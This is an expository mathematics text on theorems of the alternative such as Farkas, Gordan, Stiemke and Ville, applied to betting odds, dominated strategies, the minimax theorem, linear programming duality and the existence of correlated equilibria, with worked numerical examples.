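The theorem numbers in Border's notes are not a reliable way to cite these results. Chambers and colleagues cite the mixed form of Farkas's alternative as Theorem 38, but Joo (2025), in *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs*, cites it as Theorem 12 of the same notes. In Border's 2020 course chapter, it is the twelfth numbered item and is numbered 25.3.7. Ball lists the notes under 2013 but gives an October 2020 version, so the numbering probably changed as Border revised them.

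### Deriving Gordan and Stiemke from Farkas

Gordan's alternative follows from Farkas's by the same rescaling as in the question about TM. If x satisfies Ax ≫ 0, we can divide x by the smallest entry of Ax, and every entry is then at least 1. So Ax ≫ 0 is feasible exactly when

Ax ≥ **1**

is feasible, where **1** is a list of ones. All the inequalities are now weak. After rewriting them as −Ax ≤ −**1**, we can use Farkas's alternative for x of any sign. It implies that the system is infeasible exactly when some y ≥ 0 satisfies

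yA = 0 and y₁ + … + yₘ > 0.

A list of nonnegative numbers has a positive sum exactly when it is semipositive, so this is Gordan's second system.

Stiemke's alternative takes more work because we don't know in advance which entry of Ax will be positive, so we try each in turn. If some x makes entry i positive and no entry negative, rescaling x gives Ax ≥ eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Otherwise, Farkas's alternative gives a vector of multipliers y⁽ⁱ⁾ ≥ 0 with y⁽ⁱ⁾A = 0 and a positive i-th entry. If no such x exists for any i, we add the vectors y⁽ⁱ⁾. Their sum is positive in every position, and its product with A is still zero. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) contains the same argument, with Farkas's lemma applied once for each element of a finite set.

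Ball needs only one application. He adds to Ax ≥ 0 the condition that the entries of Ax sum to at least 1. Let ŷ ≥ 0 be the multipliers on Ax ≥ 0 and t the multiplier on the added condition. A certificate must have t > 0, because only the added condition has a nonzero right-hand side. Each row appears once in the sum, so row i has a combined multiplier of ŷᵢ + t, which is positive.

These arguments rely on the zeros on the right-hand side. For a system such as Ax ≪ b, rescaling x alone could violate a constraint that x satisfied. Ball therefore multiplies both sides by an additional unknown t ≥ 1, large enough to make every gap at least 1. Writing u for tx turns the system into Au + **1** ≤ tb, which is linear in u and t.

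### Ball's theorem as a procedure

Ball's unified theorem allows four types of constraint in the same system:

- equations, A₁x = b₁
- weak inequalities, A₂x ≤ b₂
- a block A₃x < b₃, in which every line holds at least weakly and at least one is strict
- a block A₄x ≪ b₄, in which every line is strict.

The system may also require x ≥ 0. We can write down its dual as follows:

1. Write every inequality with the unknowns on the left and "≤" or "<" in the middle.
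2. Give each line a multiplier. The multiplier of an equation can have either sign, but the multiplier of an inequality can't be negative.
3. Add up the weighted lines. Each unknown must have a coefficient of zero in the sum, or at least zero if the system requires x ≥ 0.
4. Require the sum of the right-hand sides to be zero or negative.
5. Require a strict contradiction. Either the right-hand side is negative, or at least one line in the "≪" block has a positive multiplier, or every line in the "<" block does.

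Step 5 has different rules for the two blocks. Every line in the "≪" block is strict, so using one of them is enough to make the whole sum strict. In the "<" block, we know that some line is strict but not which one, so we have to use them all.

If the original system lacks one of these types, we leave out the multipliers for that type. Border's statement of Motzkin's theorem requires at least one strict inequality, and Olvi Mangasarian treats a similar restriction as essential in a textbook. Ball finds that the results hold without it.

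The four types of constraint have 15 nonempty combinations. Each can come with or without x ≥ 0, and with zero or other numbers on the right-hand side, which makes 15 × 2 × 2 = 60 theorems. Ball tabulates sixteen named results, and all are among the 60 except Morris's, which needs a further step because it involves a choice among systems. In *A universal theorem of the alternative*, Bartl derives from Farkas's lemma another general result that contains the theorems of Motzkin and Tucker.

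To see the procedure at work, return to the game in which both players want to match. Is there a correlated equilibrium in which they miss each other (at TM or BL) more often than they match (at TL or BM)? Two of the incentive inequalities are enough to rule this out:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 9q(BL) − q(BM) ≤ 0 | 1 |
| 9q(TM) − q(BM) ≤ 0 | 1 |
| q(TL) + q(BM) − q(TM) − q(BL) < 0 | 2 |

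The weighted sum is

2q(TL) + 7q(TM) + 7q(BL) + 0·q(BM) < 0.

This is impossible because no probability is negative. The right-hand side is zero, so the proof depends on the positive multiplier of the strict inequality.

### Common mistakes

A sign error can make compatible conditions look contradictory. Multiplying x ≤ 1 by 1 and x ≤ 2 by −1, then adding them without reversing the second inequality, gives 0 ≤ −1. Notation can also mislead. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Motzkin transposition theorem*, Ax > 0 means that every entry of Ax is positive, which is Gordan's condition, but in Border's notation it expresses Stiemke's. Border also points out a misprint in Motzkin's 1951 statement of the theorem, which has Ax ≪ 0 instead of Ax ≫ 0.

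**Forgetting the zero solution.** If all the right-hand sides are zero and all the inequalities are weak, x = 0 is a solution and no certificate exists. Suppose we ask whether the players can miss at least as often as they match. The last constraint in the table becomes weak, and setting all four probabilities to zero satisfies every line. We now need the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. With multipliers 1, 1 and 3 for the inequalities and −1 for this equation, the sum is

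2q(TL) + 5q(TM) + 5q(BL) + 0·q(BM) ≤ −1,

so the answer is still no.

*Farkas' Lemma and Complete Indifference* (2024) gives another example from game theory. Equations of the form Dx = 0 require certain payoffs to be equal, and one more equation requires the entries of x to add up to 1. Only that last equation has a nonzero right-hand side, so its multiplier v can't be zero. With v positive, the other multipliers w must make every entry of wD at most −v, and therefore negative. Excluding x = 0 thus turns a weak condition on the multipliers into a strict one, as in Gordan's alternative.

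Replacing a strict inequality with a weak one can make an infeasible system feasible. The conditions x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0 contradict each other, but if ">" is weakened to "≥", x₁ = x₂ satisfies both. The same mistake can occur in the dual, where multipliers that produce only 0 ≤ 0 don't prove that the system is infeasible.

### A worked example: betting odds

Border's betting theorem is a model for the arguments about games in later sections. A bookmaker posts odds on events, such as the possible results of a horse race. At odds of 3 to 1 against a horse, a bet of 25 cents wins 75 cents if the horse wins and loses the 25 cents otherwise. This is the same as paying 25 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the horse wins. In general, odds of λ to 1 against an event E correspond to a ticket price of

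c(E) = 1/(1 + λ).

Border assumes a frictionless market, where bettors can buy or sell any number of tickets at the posted prices, including fractions of a ticket.

Suppose three horses, Ash, Birch and Cedar, run a race that exactly one of them wins. The odds against them are 1 to 1, 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the tickets cost 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The table shows a bettor's gain from buying one ticket.

| Winner | Ash ticket | Birch ticket | Cedar ticket |
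|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1/2 | −1/3 | −1/4 |
| Birch | −1/2 | 2/3 | −1/4 |
| Cedar | −1/2 | −1/3 | 3/4 |

Each row adds up to −1/12 because the three prices add up to 13/12 and only one ticket pays out. Someone who sells one ticket of each kind therefore gains 1/12 of a dollar whichever horse wins. A set of bets that guarantees a profit against the bookmaker is called a "Dutch book".

Prices can also be inconsistent across overlapping events. If tickets on Ash and Birch cost 1/2 and 1/3, but a ticket on "Ash or Birch" costs 3/4, a bettor can buy the combined ticket and sell the two separate ones. The payouts cancel whichever horse wins, and the bettor keeps 5/6 − 3/4 = 1/12.

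According to the betting theorem, every inconsistency allows a sure win. Either the posted prices are a probability, meaning that some probabilities p(s) for the individual states s satisfy

c(E) = Σ p(s), summed over the states s in E,

for every event E, or some combination of bets wins a positive amount in every state.

For the proof, let A be the table of gains for any finite set of states and events. The entry in row s and column E is 1 − c(E) if E occurs in state s, and −c(E) if it doesn't. Let x(E) be the number of tickets on E that the bettor buys, with negative numbers for sales. Then Ax lists the bettor's total gain in each state, and a sure win is a solution of

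Ax ≫ 0.

Every inequality is strict, the right-hand side is zero, and x can have either sign, so this is a case for Gordan's alternative. If there is no sure win, some semipositive y satisfies yA = 0. We can divide y by the sum of its entries to get a list p of probabilities, which still satisfies pA = 0. For the column that belongs to E, this means

Σ p(s) over the states in E − c(E) · Σ p(s) over all states = 0.

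The probabilities of all states add up to 1, so c(E) equals the probability of E. Conversely, if the prices are a probability p, every combination of bets has an expected gain of zero under p, so it can't win in every state.

If we lengthen the odds against Cedar to 5 to 1, its ticket costs 1/6 and the prices 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 add up to 1. These prices are then the probabilities p, and no sure win exists. The probabilities needn't be accurate, since the bookmaker is safe from a sure loss at these prices even if Cedar is lame.

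Different rules for the bettor require different alternatives. Many bookmakers sell bets but don't buy them, which adds the condition x ≥ 0 and leads to Ville's alternative. If there is no sure win, this alternative gives a probability p with pA ≤ 0, which means that every event costs at least its probability. The original prices of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 now rule out a sure win, because they are at least as high as the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The prices add up to 1/12 more than the probabilities, and this excess is the bookmaker's margin.

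A bettor might instead settle for a combination that never loses and wins in at least one state. This is Stiemke's condition, Ax > 0, and ruling it out requires a p that gives every state a positive probability. If the three tickets cost 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the prices are a probability, so no sure win exists, but the free ticket on Cedar can win money and cannot lose any. Border applies Stiemke's alternative to financial assets in the same way. Either some portfolio never costs money, today or in any state tomorrow, and brings in money at least once, or there are positive prices for "one dollar tomorrow in state s" that reproduce today's price of every asset.

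Gordan's alternative also applies to bets that depend on information. In another of Border's examples, someone picks an urn θ and draws a signal s from it, with known probability p_θ(s). The bookmaker sees the signal but not the urn, and posts a price c(T, s) for a ticket on "the urn is in the set T". Each row of the matrix now belongs to an urn, and each column to a pair (T, s), with the entry

(1 − c(T, s)) · p_θ(s) if θ is in T, and −c(T, s) · p_θ(s) otherwise.

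A solution of Ax ≫ 0 is a betting strategy with a positive expected gain for every urn. If none exists, Gordan's alternative gives a probability P over the urns such that, for every T and s,

Σ P(θ)p_θ(s) over the urns in T = c(T, s) · Σ P(θ)p_θ(s) over all urns.

When the sum on the right isn't zero, dividing by it gives Bayes's rule. The bookmaker's prices are then the probabilities that someone with initial beliefs P would hold after seeing the signal.

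## Dominated strategies and zero-sum games

A player who must act without knowing what the opponents will do is much like the bettor at the racetrack. The opponents' possible actions are the states, and each of the player's actions has a payoff in each state. By the betting theorem, either the prices come from a probability or some combination of bets wins in every state. Similarly, either an action is optimal under some belief about the opponents, or some mixed strategy does better than that action whatever they do.

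### Beliefs and strict dominance

Let a be the action in question, a′ any other action of the same player, and s a combination of the opponents' actions. A belief is a probability distribution p over these combinations. Let G be the table of gains from giving up a, with one row for each a′, one column for each s, and the entries

G(a′, s) = u(a′, s) − u(a, s).

The belief p makes a optimal if no switch has a positive expected gain:

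Gp ≤ 0, p ≥ 0, and the entries of p add up to 1.

This is a system in the mixed form. If it is infeasible, Farkas's alternative gives multipliers y ≥ 0 for the inequalities and t for the equation, with yG + t**1** ≥ 0 and t < 0. Every entry of yG is then at least −t, which is positive. Since y can't be zero, we can divide it by the sum of its entries to get a mixed strategy σ, which satisfies

Σ σ(a′)u(a′, s) > u(a, s) for every s.

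In this case σ *strictly dominates* a. Conversely, if σ does better than a against every s, it also does better on average under any belief. Some action in σ must then do better than a under that belief, so a is not optimal.

Pearce (1984) proved this equivalence for two-player games in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*. Economists often prove it by separating two convex sets, but Ball lists it among the results that can be proved more directly with a theorem of the alternative.

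Suppose a player has three actions and the opponent has two:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 3 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 |

If the player believes that left has probability p, C is optimal only if 1 ≥ 3p and 1 ≥ 3(1 − p). Adding these inequalities gives 2 ≥ 3, which is false, so C is not optimal under any belief. The sum gives both inequalities the same multiplier, so the dominating strategy plays U and D with probability 1/2 each. Its expected payoff is 3/2 against both left and right, while C's payoff is 1.

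Neither U nor D dominates C alone, since each gives a payoff of 0 in one of the columns. This is why the theorem needs mixed strategies. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) has another example of an action that is never optimal although no single action dominates it.

If C yields 2 in both columns, it is optimal under the belief p = 1/2, because U and D then yield 3/2 on average. We can use the same belief to prove that no mixed strategy dominates C. Any mix of U and D averages 3/2 over the two columns, so its payoff can't exceed 2 in both.

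Pearce's larger question was what we can infer about a game's outcome from the players' rationality and information alone. If C gives a payoff of 1, a rational player won't choose it, and an opponent who knows this can rule it out. Suppose the opponent always gets 1 from left, but gets 2 from right against C and 0 otherwise. Right is optimal if C is likely enough, but left is better once the opponent rules out C. If the other player follows this reasoning, they choose U. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) recounts that repeatedly removing strictly dominated actions leaves the *rationalizable* ones, and that repeatedly removing actions that are never optimal leaves the same set.

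The weights in σ also show that a strictly dominated action can't occur in a correlated equilibrium. Take the incentive inequalities for a player who hears a, multiply the one for each alternative a′ by σ(a′), and add them:

Σ q(a, s) · [u(a, s) − Σ σ(a′)u(a′, s)] ≥ 0,

where the outer sum runs over s. Every bracket is negative, so q(a, s) must be zero for every s.

### Weak dominance and cautious beliefs

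A mixed strategy *weakly dominates* a if it never does worse than a and does better against at least one combination s. In the notation above, some y ≥ 0 makes yG semipositive. These conditions belong in Ball's "<" block. Every line in that block needs a positive multiplier. Calling the multipliers p, we get the alternative

Gp ≤ 0, p ≫ 0.

After rescaling, p is a belief that makes action a optimal and gives every combination of the opponents' actions a positive probability. Such a belief exists exactly when no mixed strategy weakly dominates a.

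For example, add to the game above an action E that pays 3 against left and −1 against right. U weakly dominates E because it pays the same against left and more against right. A player who is certain of left can still choose E, but E is not optimal under any belief that gives both columns positive probability.

Now suppose C yields 3/2 in both columns. C is then optimal only under the belief that the two columns are equally likely, but this belief gives both columns positive probability. The half-half mix of U and D ties with C in both columns, and no mix weakly dominates C.

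### Why beliefs must allow correlation

With two or more opponents, each column of G stands for one combination of their actions. The theorem's p can be any distribution over these combinations, including one that correlates the opponents' actions. The equivalence can fail if we require the player to believe that the opponents act independently.

Suppose two opponents each show heads or tails, and a third player chooses among four actions with these payoffs:

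| | both heads | one of each | both tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **T** | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **M** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **S** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the player believes that the opponents always match, with heads and tails equally likely, then H, T and M each have an expected payoff of 3, and S has an expected payoff of 2. M is therefore optimal under this belief, so no mixed strategy strictly dominates it.

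Now suppose the player believes that the opponents act independently and show heads with probabilities h and k. M's payoff is always the average of the payoffs from H and T, so M can be optimal only if H and T have equal expected payoffs. This requires hk = (1 − h)(1 − k), or h + k = 1. M's expected payoff is then 6h(1 − h), which is at most 3/2, so S is better. M is never optimal under an independent belief, although no strategy dominates it.

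Independence is a product condition, like the one that separates Nash equilibria from other correlated equilibria, and it makes the system nonlinear, so the theorems of the alternative no longer apply. *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* states Pearce's equivalence for two-player games, where each player has only one opponent and independence adds no restriction. *Interim correlated rationalizability* notes that when the players know the payoffs, allowing correlated beliefs can change which actions are rationalizable only if there are three or more players.

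A player's beliefs about two opponents' choices can be correlated even if the opponents choose separately. For example, the player might think that both learned the game from the same book but not know which book. Seeing one opponent show heads would then make the player think the other is more likely to show heads too.

### The minimax theorem from Ville's alternative

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let A be the payoff matrix, whose entries are the amounts that the column player pays the row player. Row chooses a mixed strategy y and column a mixed strategy x, so the expected payment is yAx. Choosing y guarantees row at least the smallest entry of yA, and choosing x limits column's expected payment to at most the largest entry of Ax. Let u be the highest amount that row can guarantee and v the lowest limit that column can enforce. Then u ≤ v. John von Neumann's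 minimax theorem of 1928 states that u = v, and this number is called the value of the game.

Von Stengel proves it by shifting the payoffs. Subtract a candidate value w from every entry of A, and call the result A − w. By Ville's alternative, which is Gordan's with nonnegative unknowns, exactly one of these is true:

- Some y ≥ 0 makes every entry of y(A − w) positive.
- Some semipositive x makes every entry of (A − w)x zero or negative.

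We can rescale y or x so that its entries add up to 1. Then either row has a mixed strategy that guarantees more than w, or column has one that limits the payment to w. When w = u, row can't guarantee more than u, so column must be able to limit the payment to u. Therefore v ≤ u, and the two are equal.

Take this game as an example:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 3 | 0 |
| **bottom** | 1 | 2 |

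If row plays top with probability 1/4, the expected payment is 3/2 against either column. If column plays left with probability 1/2, the expected payment is 3/2 against either row. The value is therefore 3/2. It can't be 1, because row's strategy guarantees row more than that in expectation, and it can't be 2, because column's strategy holds the expected payment to 3/2.

Ville published his theorem in 1938, and von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made it the main step in their 1944 proof of the minimax theorem. Conversely, applying the minimax theorem to A − w yields Ville's alternative.

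In 1946, L. H. Loomis found a short proof by induction on the size of the matrix that uses no theorem of the alternative. Suppose u < v, and let x and y be the column and row players' best strategies. Then either some row gives a payment below v against x, or some column gives a payment above u against y. In the first case, Loomis deletes that row. The smaller game has a value by induction, and this value is at most u because the row player has fewer choices. If the column player mixes a little of the best strategy for the smaller game into x, the payment falls below v in all the remaining rows and, if the change is small enough, stays below v in the deleted row. This contradicts the definition of v. The case of a column is similar.

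The minimax theorem gives another proof of the result on dominated actions. Consider a zero-sum game with payoff matrix G, in which one player chooses a replacement for action a and an adversary chooses the belief. The value of this game is positive exactly when some mixed strategy strictly dominates a. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* uses this argument to show that the equivalence holds with a margin. If a falls short of the best reply by at least some amount under every belief, a single mixed strategy does better than a by at least that amount in every column. In the first example, the margin is 1/2 when C's payoff is 1.

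### Linear programming duality and Dantzig's missing case

We have already seen that Farkas's alternative and linear programming duality can each be used to prove the other. Duality also proves the minimax theorem, because the two players' problems are dual linear programs. If the value v is positive, which we can ensure by adding a constant to every payoff, we can divide the strategies by v and write the problems as

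maximize x₁ + … + xₙ subject to Ax ≤ **1**, x ≥ 0

minimize y₁ + … + yₘ subject to yA ≥ **1**, y ≥ 0.

In the example with value 3/2, the solutions are x = (1/3, 1/3) and y = (1/6, 1/2). The entries of each add up to 2/3, which is 1/v, and multiplying them by 3/2 gives the players' strategies. *A canonical game* (Brooks and Reny, 2023) credits von Neumann with pointing out this construction in 1947.

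Going from the minimax theorem to duality is harder. In 1951, Dantzig turned the problem "maximize c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, x ≥ 0" into a zero-sum game with this payoff matrix, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged:

| | y | x | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y** | 0 | A | −b |
| **x** | −Aᵀ | 0 | c |
| **t** | b | −c | 0 |

The game treats both players alike, so its value is zero. An optimal strategy consists of nonnegative y, x and t that add up to 1 and satisfy

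Ax ≤ tb, yA ≥ tc, y·b ≤ c·x.

If t > 0, dividing x and y by t gives optimal solutions of the linear program and its dual. If y·b < c·x, then t is zero and at least one of the two programs is infeasible. But if t = 0 and y·b = c·x, the strategy doesn't show whether the programs have optimal solutions.

Von Stengel gives a simple example in which an optimal strategy has t = 0. The problem is to maximize x₂ subject to x₂ ≤ 1, with x₁ and x₂ nonnegative. The maximum is 1, but x₁ appears in neither the constraint nor the objective, so its row and column in Dantzig's matrix contain only zeros. Always playing that row is optimal, and it has t = 0. Changing the numbers slightly doesn't always fix this. If the objective becomes εx₁ + x₂ with a small positive ε, the program no longer has a maximum.

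Dantzig acknowledged the missing case. Textbooks later handled it by using a version of Farkas's lemma to show that some optimal strategy always settles the question. Adler (2010), in *The Equivalence of Linear Programs and Zero-Sum Games*, objected that this route "amounts to a tautology" because Farkas's lemma already proves duality directly.

Adler's own repair is to solve a series of games, starting with one for the system Ax = b, x ≥ 0. If that game doesn't settle whether the system is feasible, its solution gives a nonzero x̃ ≥ 0 with Ax̃ = 0. Adding a large multiple of x̃ to a solution of Ax = b keeps the equations true and makes every unknown with a positive entry in x̃ as large as we like. We can therefore drop the condition that these unknowns be nonnegative, use the equations to eliminate them, and set up a smaller game. After at most n rounds, where n is the number of unknowns,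 we have either a solution or a dual certificate. This proves Farkas's alternative from the minimax theorem.

Adler also showed that a single game is enough if we add an upper bound on the unknowns. But Brooks and Reny point out that the proof that this game works relies on duality itself. They constructed a game that avoids this problem, in which one player proposes a solution and the other looks for a weighted combination of constraints that the proposed solution violates. Every equilibrium of their game yields either a solution or a certificate that none exists.

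Their method also applies directly to a system Ax ≤ b, x ≥ 0. For example, suppose a single unknown x has to satisfy x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2. One player chooses a constraint and the other chooses x = 0 or x = 6, where 6 is a sufficiently large bound. The payoff is the amount by which x violates the constraint:

| | x = 6 | x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **x ≤ 1** | 5 | −1 |
| **x ≥ 2** | −4 | 2 |

In equilibrium, the first player chooses each constraint with probability 1/2, and the second plays x = 6 with probability 1/4. The value of the game is 1/2. Because the value is positive, the system is infeasible, and the first player's probabilities are the multipliers that prove it. Adding half of x ≤ 1 to half of −x ≤ −2 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/2. The second player's average choice, x = 3/2, violates each constraint by 1/2, and every other x violates one of them by more.

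If we replace x ≥ 2 with x ≥ 1/2, the value becomes −1/4, and the second player's average choice is x = 3/4, which satisfies both constraints.

Von Stengel obtains a similar result by adding one row to Dantzig's game. The new row has a large negative number, −M, in the column for t and ones elsewhere, which forces the column player to give t a positive probability whenever both linear programs are feasible. If they aren't both feasible, the row player's optimal strategy is a certificate of that. When the entries of A, b and c are rational, their sizes determine a suitable M. M appears only once in this game, while Brooks and Reny multiply all of A by their large number.

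Von Stengel avoids calling these theorems "equivalent" because all true theorems are logically equivalent. It is more useful to ask how much work it takes to derive one from another. Ball finds that a theorem of the alternative is usually more convenient than minimax or duality for economic applications other than zero-sum games and linear programming.

### When can a player be made indifferent?

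An action is dominated if no belief makes it optimal. A related question is whether the opponent has a strategy that gives all of a player's actions the same expected payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, a player randomizes over all their actions only if the opponent plays such a strategy.

*Farkas' Lemma and Complete Indifference*, by Florian Herold and Christoph Kuzmics, answers this question for two-player games. Let Δ be the matrix whose rows are the differences between the payoffs of consecutive actions (first minus second, second minus third, and so on). The opponent's strategy x makes the player indifferent among all actions exactly when Δx = 0. By Farkas's alternative, such a strategy exists exactly when no vector of weights w makes every entry of wΔ positive. Geometrically, each column d of Δ defines a half-space, the set of vectors w with w·d ≤ 0. Indifference is possible exactly when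 these half-spaces cover the whole space.

We can also state this condition in terms of dominance. Each row of Δ is the difference between two actions' payoffs, so wΔ is a combination of the actions' payoffs with weights that add up to zero. The positive and negative weights therefore have equal totals in absolute value, and rescaling them gives two mixed strategies. The one formed from the positive weights has a higher payoff in every column. A player can therefore be made indifferent among all actions exactly when no mixed strategy strictly dominates another.

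This is more demanding than having no dominated actions. In the game with U, D and C, suppose again that C yields 2. No mixed strategy strictly dominates any of the three actions, but C strictly dominates the half-half mix of U and D. The player is indifferent between U and D only under the even belief, and under that belief C is better than both.

With two actions and two columns, there is only one row of differences, and the player can be made indifferent unless the row's two entries are both positive or both negative. In the game of chicken from the first section, top minus bottom is −1 against left and 2 against right, so indifference is possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating minus defecting is −4 in one column and −1 in the other, so indifference is impossible because defecting is always better.

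Herold and Kuzmics also study symmetric games with three actions. Leaving aside ties between payoffs, they find six families of games whose only symmetric equilibrium uses all three actions. One family has these payoffs for the row player, where a, b and c lie between 0 and 1:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | a | 0 | c |
| **3** | 1 | b | 0 |

The family requires a + c > 1. If a + c < 1, we can choose a probability r between c and 1 − a. Playing action 1 with probability r and action 3 otherwise yields 1 − r in the first column and r in the third, more than action 2 yields in either. It also yields a positive payoff in the second column, where action 2 yields zero, so this mixture strictly dominates action 2.

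An equilibrium in which both players use all their actions requires that each can be made indifferent, but this is not quite sufficient, because the opponent's strategy x may have to leave out some actions. For instance, a player whose only actions are U and E is indifferent between them only when the opponent plays left for certain. By Stiemke's alternative, some x ≫ 0 satisfies Δx = 0 exactly when no w makes wΔ semipositive, which means that no mixed strategy weakly dominates another. A two-player game has an equilibrium that uses every action exactly when neither player has a mixed strategy that weakly dominates another.

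## Why every finite game has a correlated equilibrium

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, which satisfies all the incentive inequalities and is therefore a correlated equilibrium. According to Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2008), in *Correlated Equilibria in Continuous Games*, this was Aumann's own argument. It is indirect because it uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some linear inequalities have a solution. Hart and Schmeidler (1989), in *Existence of Correlated Equilibria*, and Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, independently found proofs that use linear duality instead.

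Both proofs have the same two steps. The first uses a theorem of the alternative to describe the multipliers that would prove that a game has no correlated equilibrium. The second uses a fact about Markov chains, which are processes that move at random between a fixed set of states, to show that no game has such multipliers.

### The multipliers that would rule out an equilibrium

Let D be the matrix with one row for each incentive inequality and one column for each action profile. Take the row for "player i hears a and considers b". If player i plays a in a profile and the others play s, the entry is player i's loss from switching,

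uᵢ(a, s) − uᵢ(b, s).

If player i plays some other action in that profile, the entry is zero. A correlated equilibrium is then a solution of

Dq ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, and the entries of q add up to 1.

To apply the mixed form of Farkas's alternative, rewrite the inequalities as −Dq ≤ 0. Let y ≥ 0 be their multipliers and t the multiplier of the equation. If the system is infeasible, some y and t satisfy

t**1** − yD ≥ 0 and t < 0.

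Every entry of yD is then at most t, and therefore negative. Written out with a multiplier yᵢ(a, b) for each incentive inequality, the entry for the profile (a₁, …, aₙ) is

W(a₁, …, aₙ) = Σᵢ Σ_b yᵢ(aᵢ, b) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)].

So either the game has a correlated equilibrium, or there are nonnegative multipliers for which W is negative at every action profile, but not both.

In matching pennies, for example, the row player picks T or B and the column player picks L or R. Column pays row 1 at TL and BR, and row pays column 1 at TR and BL. The table lists the losses from each switch, with multipliers of 2, 1, 1 and 3.

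| | T to B | B to T | L to R | R to L | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiplier** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | |
| **TL** | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| **TR** | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **BL** | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **BR** | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

At BR, for instance, row would lose 2 by switching to T and column would gain 2 by switching to L, so W = 1 × 2 + 3 × (−2) = −4. The multipliers are not a certificate, because W is negative only at BR.

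We can think of yᵢ(a, b) as the strength of a critic's complaint that player i should have played b instead of a. A certificate would be a list of complaints, fixed in advance, that is justified on balance whatever the players do. Nau and McCardle consider it intuitively clear that a finite game can't have one, because it would be terribly unfair if the players had no way to avoid justified criticism.

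Farkas's alternative alone doesn't prove that every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, because it doesn't establish which of the two systems has a solution. It applies to any matrix D, including matrices for which a certificate exists. Suppose a single player has two actions, and D has rows (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The conditions are then −q₁ ≥ 0 and −q₂ ≥ 0, which force both probabilities to be zero, and the multipliers (1, 1) are a certificate. This D can't come from a game, because the player would gain by switching from either action to the other. In a game, the loss from switching from a to b is the gain from switching from b to a. The second step of the proof has to use this fact.

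### The Markov-chain step

Consider one player's multipliers. Spread a total probability of 1 over the player's actions and let it flow between them, with yᵢ(a, b) as the rate from a to b. This means that the flow from a to b is the probability on a times yᵢ(a, b). In a *stationary distribution* xᵢ, every action loses as much probability as it gains:

xᵢ(a) · Σ_b yᵢ(a, b) = Σ_c xᵢ(c) · yᵢ(c, a) for every action a.

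Suppose a player in rock, paper, scissors has a multiplier of 1 for switching from rock to paper, 2 from paper to scissors, 3 from scissors to rock, and 0 for the other switches. The flow runs around a circle, so it must be the same on all three legs. This gives probabilities of 6/11 for rock, 3/11 for paper and 2/11 for scissors, and each leg carries 6/11. If the player uses these probabilities against a fixed opposing action s, the player's part of W averages

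(6/11) · {[u(rock, s) − u(paper, s)] + [u(paper, s) − u(scissors, s)] + [u(scissors, s) − u(rock, s)]} = 0.

Everything cancels, and we never had to look up the payoffs.

The same cancellation works for any multipliers. If the other players' actions are s, player i's part of W has the average

Σ_a Σ_b xᵢ(a) · yᵢ(a, b) · [uᵢ(a, s) − uᵢ(b, s)].

Each payoff uᵢ(a, s) appears with a plus sign when a is the action the player leaves and with a minus sign when a is the one the player switches to. As von Stengel shows line by line, collecting these terms gives uᵢ(a, s) the coefficient

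xᵢ(a) · Σ_b yᵢ(a, b) − Σ_c xᵢ(c) · yᵢ(c, a),

which is zero because xᵢ is stationary.

Let all the players choose independently, each from their own stationary distribution. Player i's part of W averages zero for every s, so it still averages zero when s is random. W is the sum of the players' parts, so it also averages zero and can't be negative at every action profile. Since this is true for any nonnegative multipliers, no certificate exists, and the game has a correlated equilibrium.

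In matching pennies, row's multipliers are 2 from T to B and 1 from B to T. Stationarity requires 2x(T) = x(B), so row plays T with probability 1/3. For column it requires x(L) = 3x(R), so column plays L with probability 3/4. Multiplying these gives the following weights:

| Profile | Probability | W | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| TR | 1/12 | 2 | 1/6 |
| BL | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
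| BR | 1/6 | −4 | −2/3 |

The last column adds up to zero.

We can also see this without algebra. Von Stengel calls the multipliers a "deviation plan" because, after rescaling, they specify how often a player should replace each action with each other one. A player who starts from a stationary distribution and follows the plan changes individual choices but still plays every action as often as before. If the opponents choose independently, the player's average payoff depends only on these frequencies, so the player gains nothing by following the plan.

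Independence is essential here. Suppose row still plays T a third of the time and column still plays L three quarters of the time, but the profiles TL, TR, BL and BR have probabilities 1/3, 0, 5/12 and 1/4. The average of W is then 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. Both players' distributions are still stationary, but a switch now also changes the correlation between row's and column's actions.

### Why a stationary distribution exists

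Nau and McCardle take the existence of stationary distributions from the standard theory of Markov chains and describe how to reach one. They divide a player's multipliers by a number large enough that the total out of each action is less than 1. Each multiplier is then the fraction of one action's probability that moves to another action in each round. In matching pennies, dividing row's multipliers by 4 moves half of T's probability to B and a quarter of B's to T. Starting from 1/2, the probability of T falls to 3/8, then to 11/32, and approaches 1/3. The process converges instead of oscillating because some probability stays at every action in each round.

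Farkas's alternative gives a proof without limits. We need an x ≥ 0 whose entries add up to 1 and for which inflow minus outflow is zero at every action. If there is none, there are multipliers v(a) for these flow equations and a negative number t with

Σ_b y(a, b) · [v(b) − v(a)] ≥ −t > 0 for every action a.

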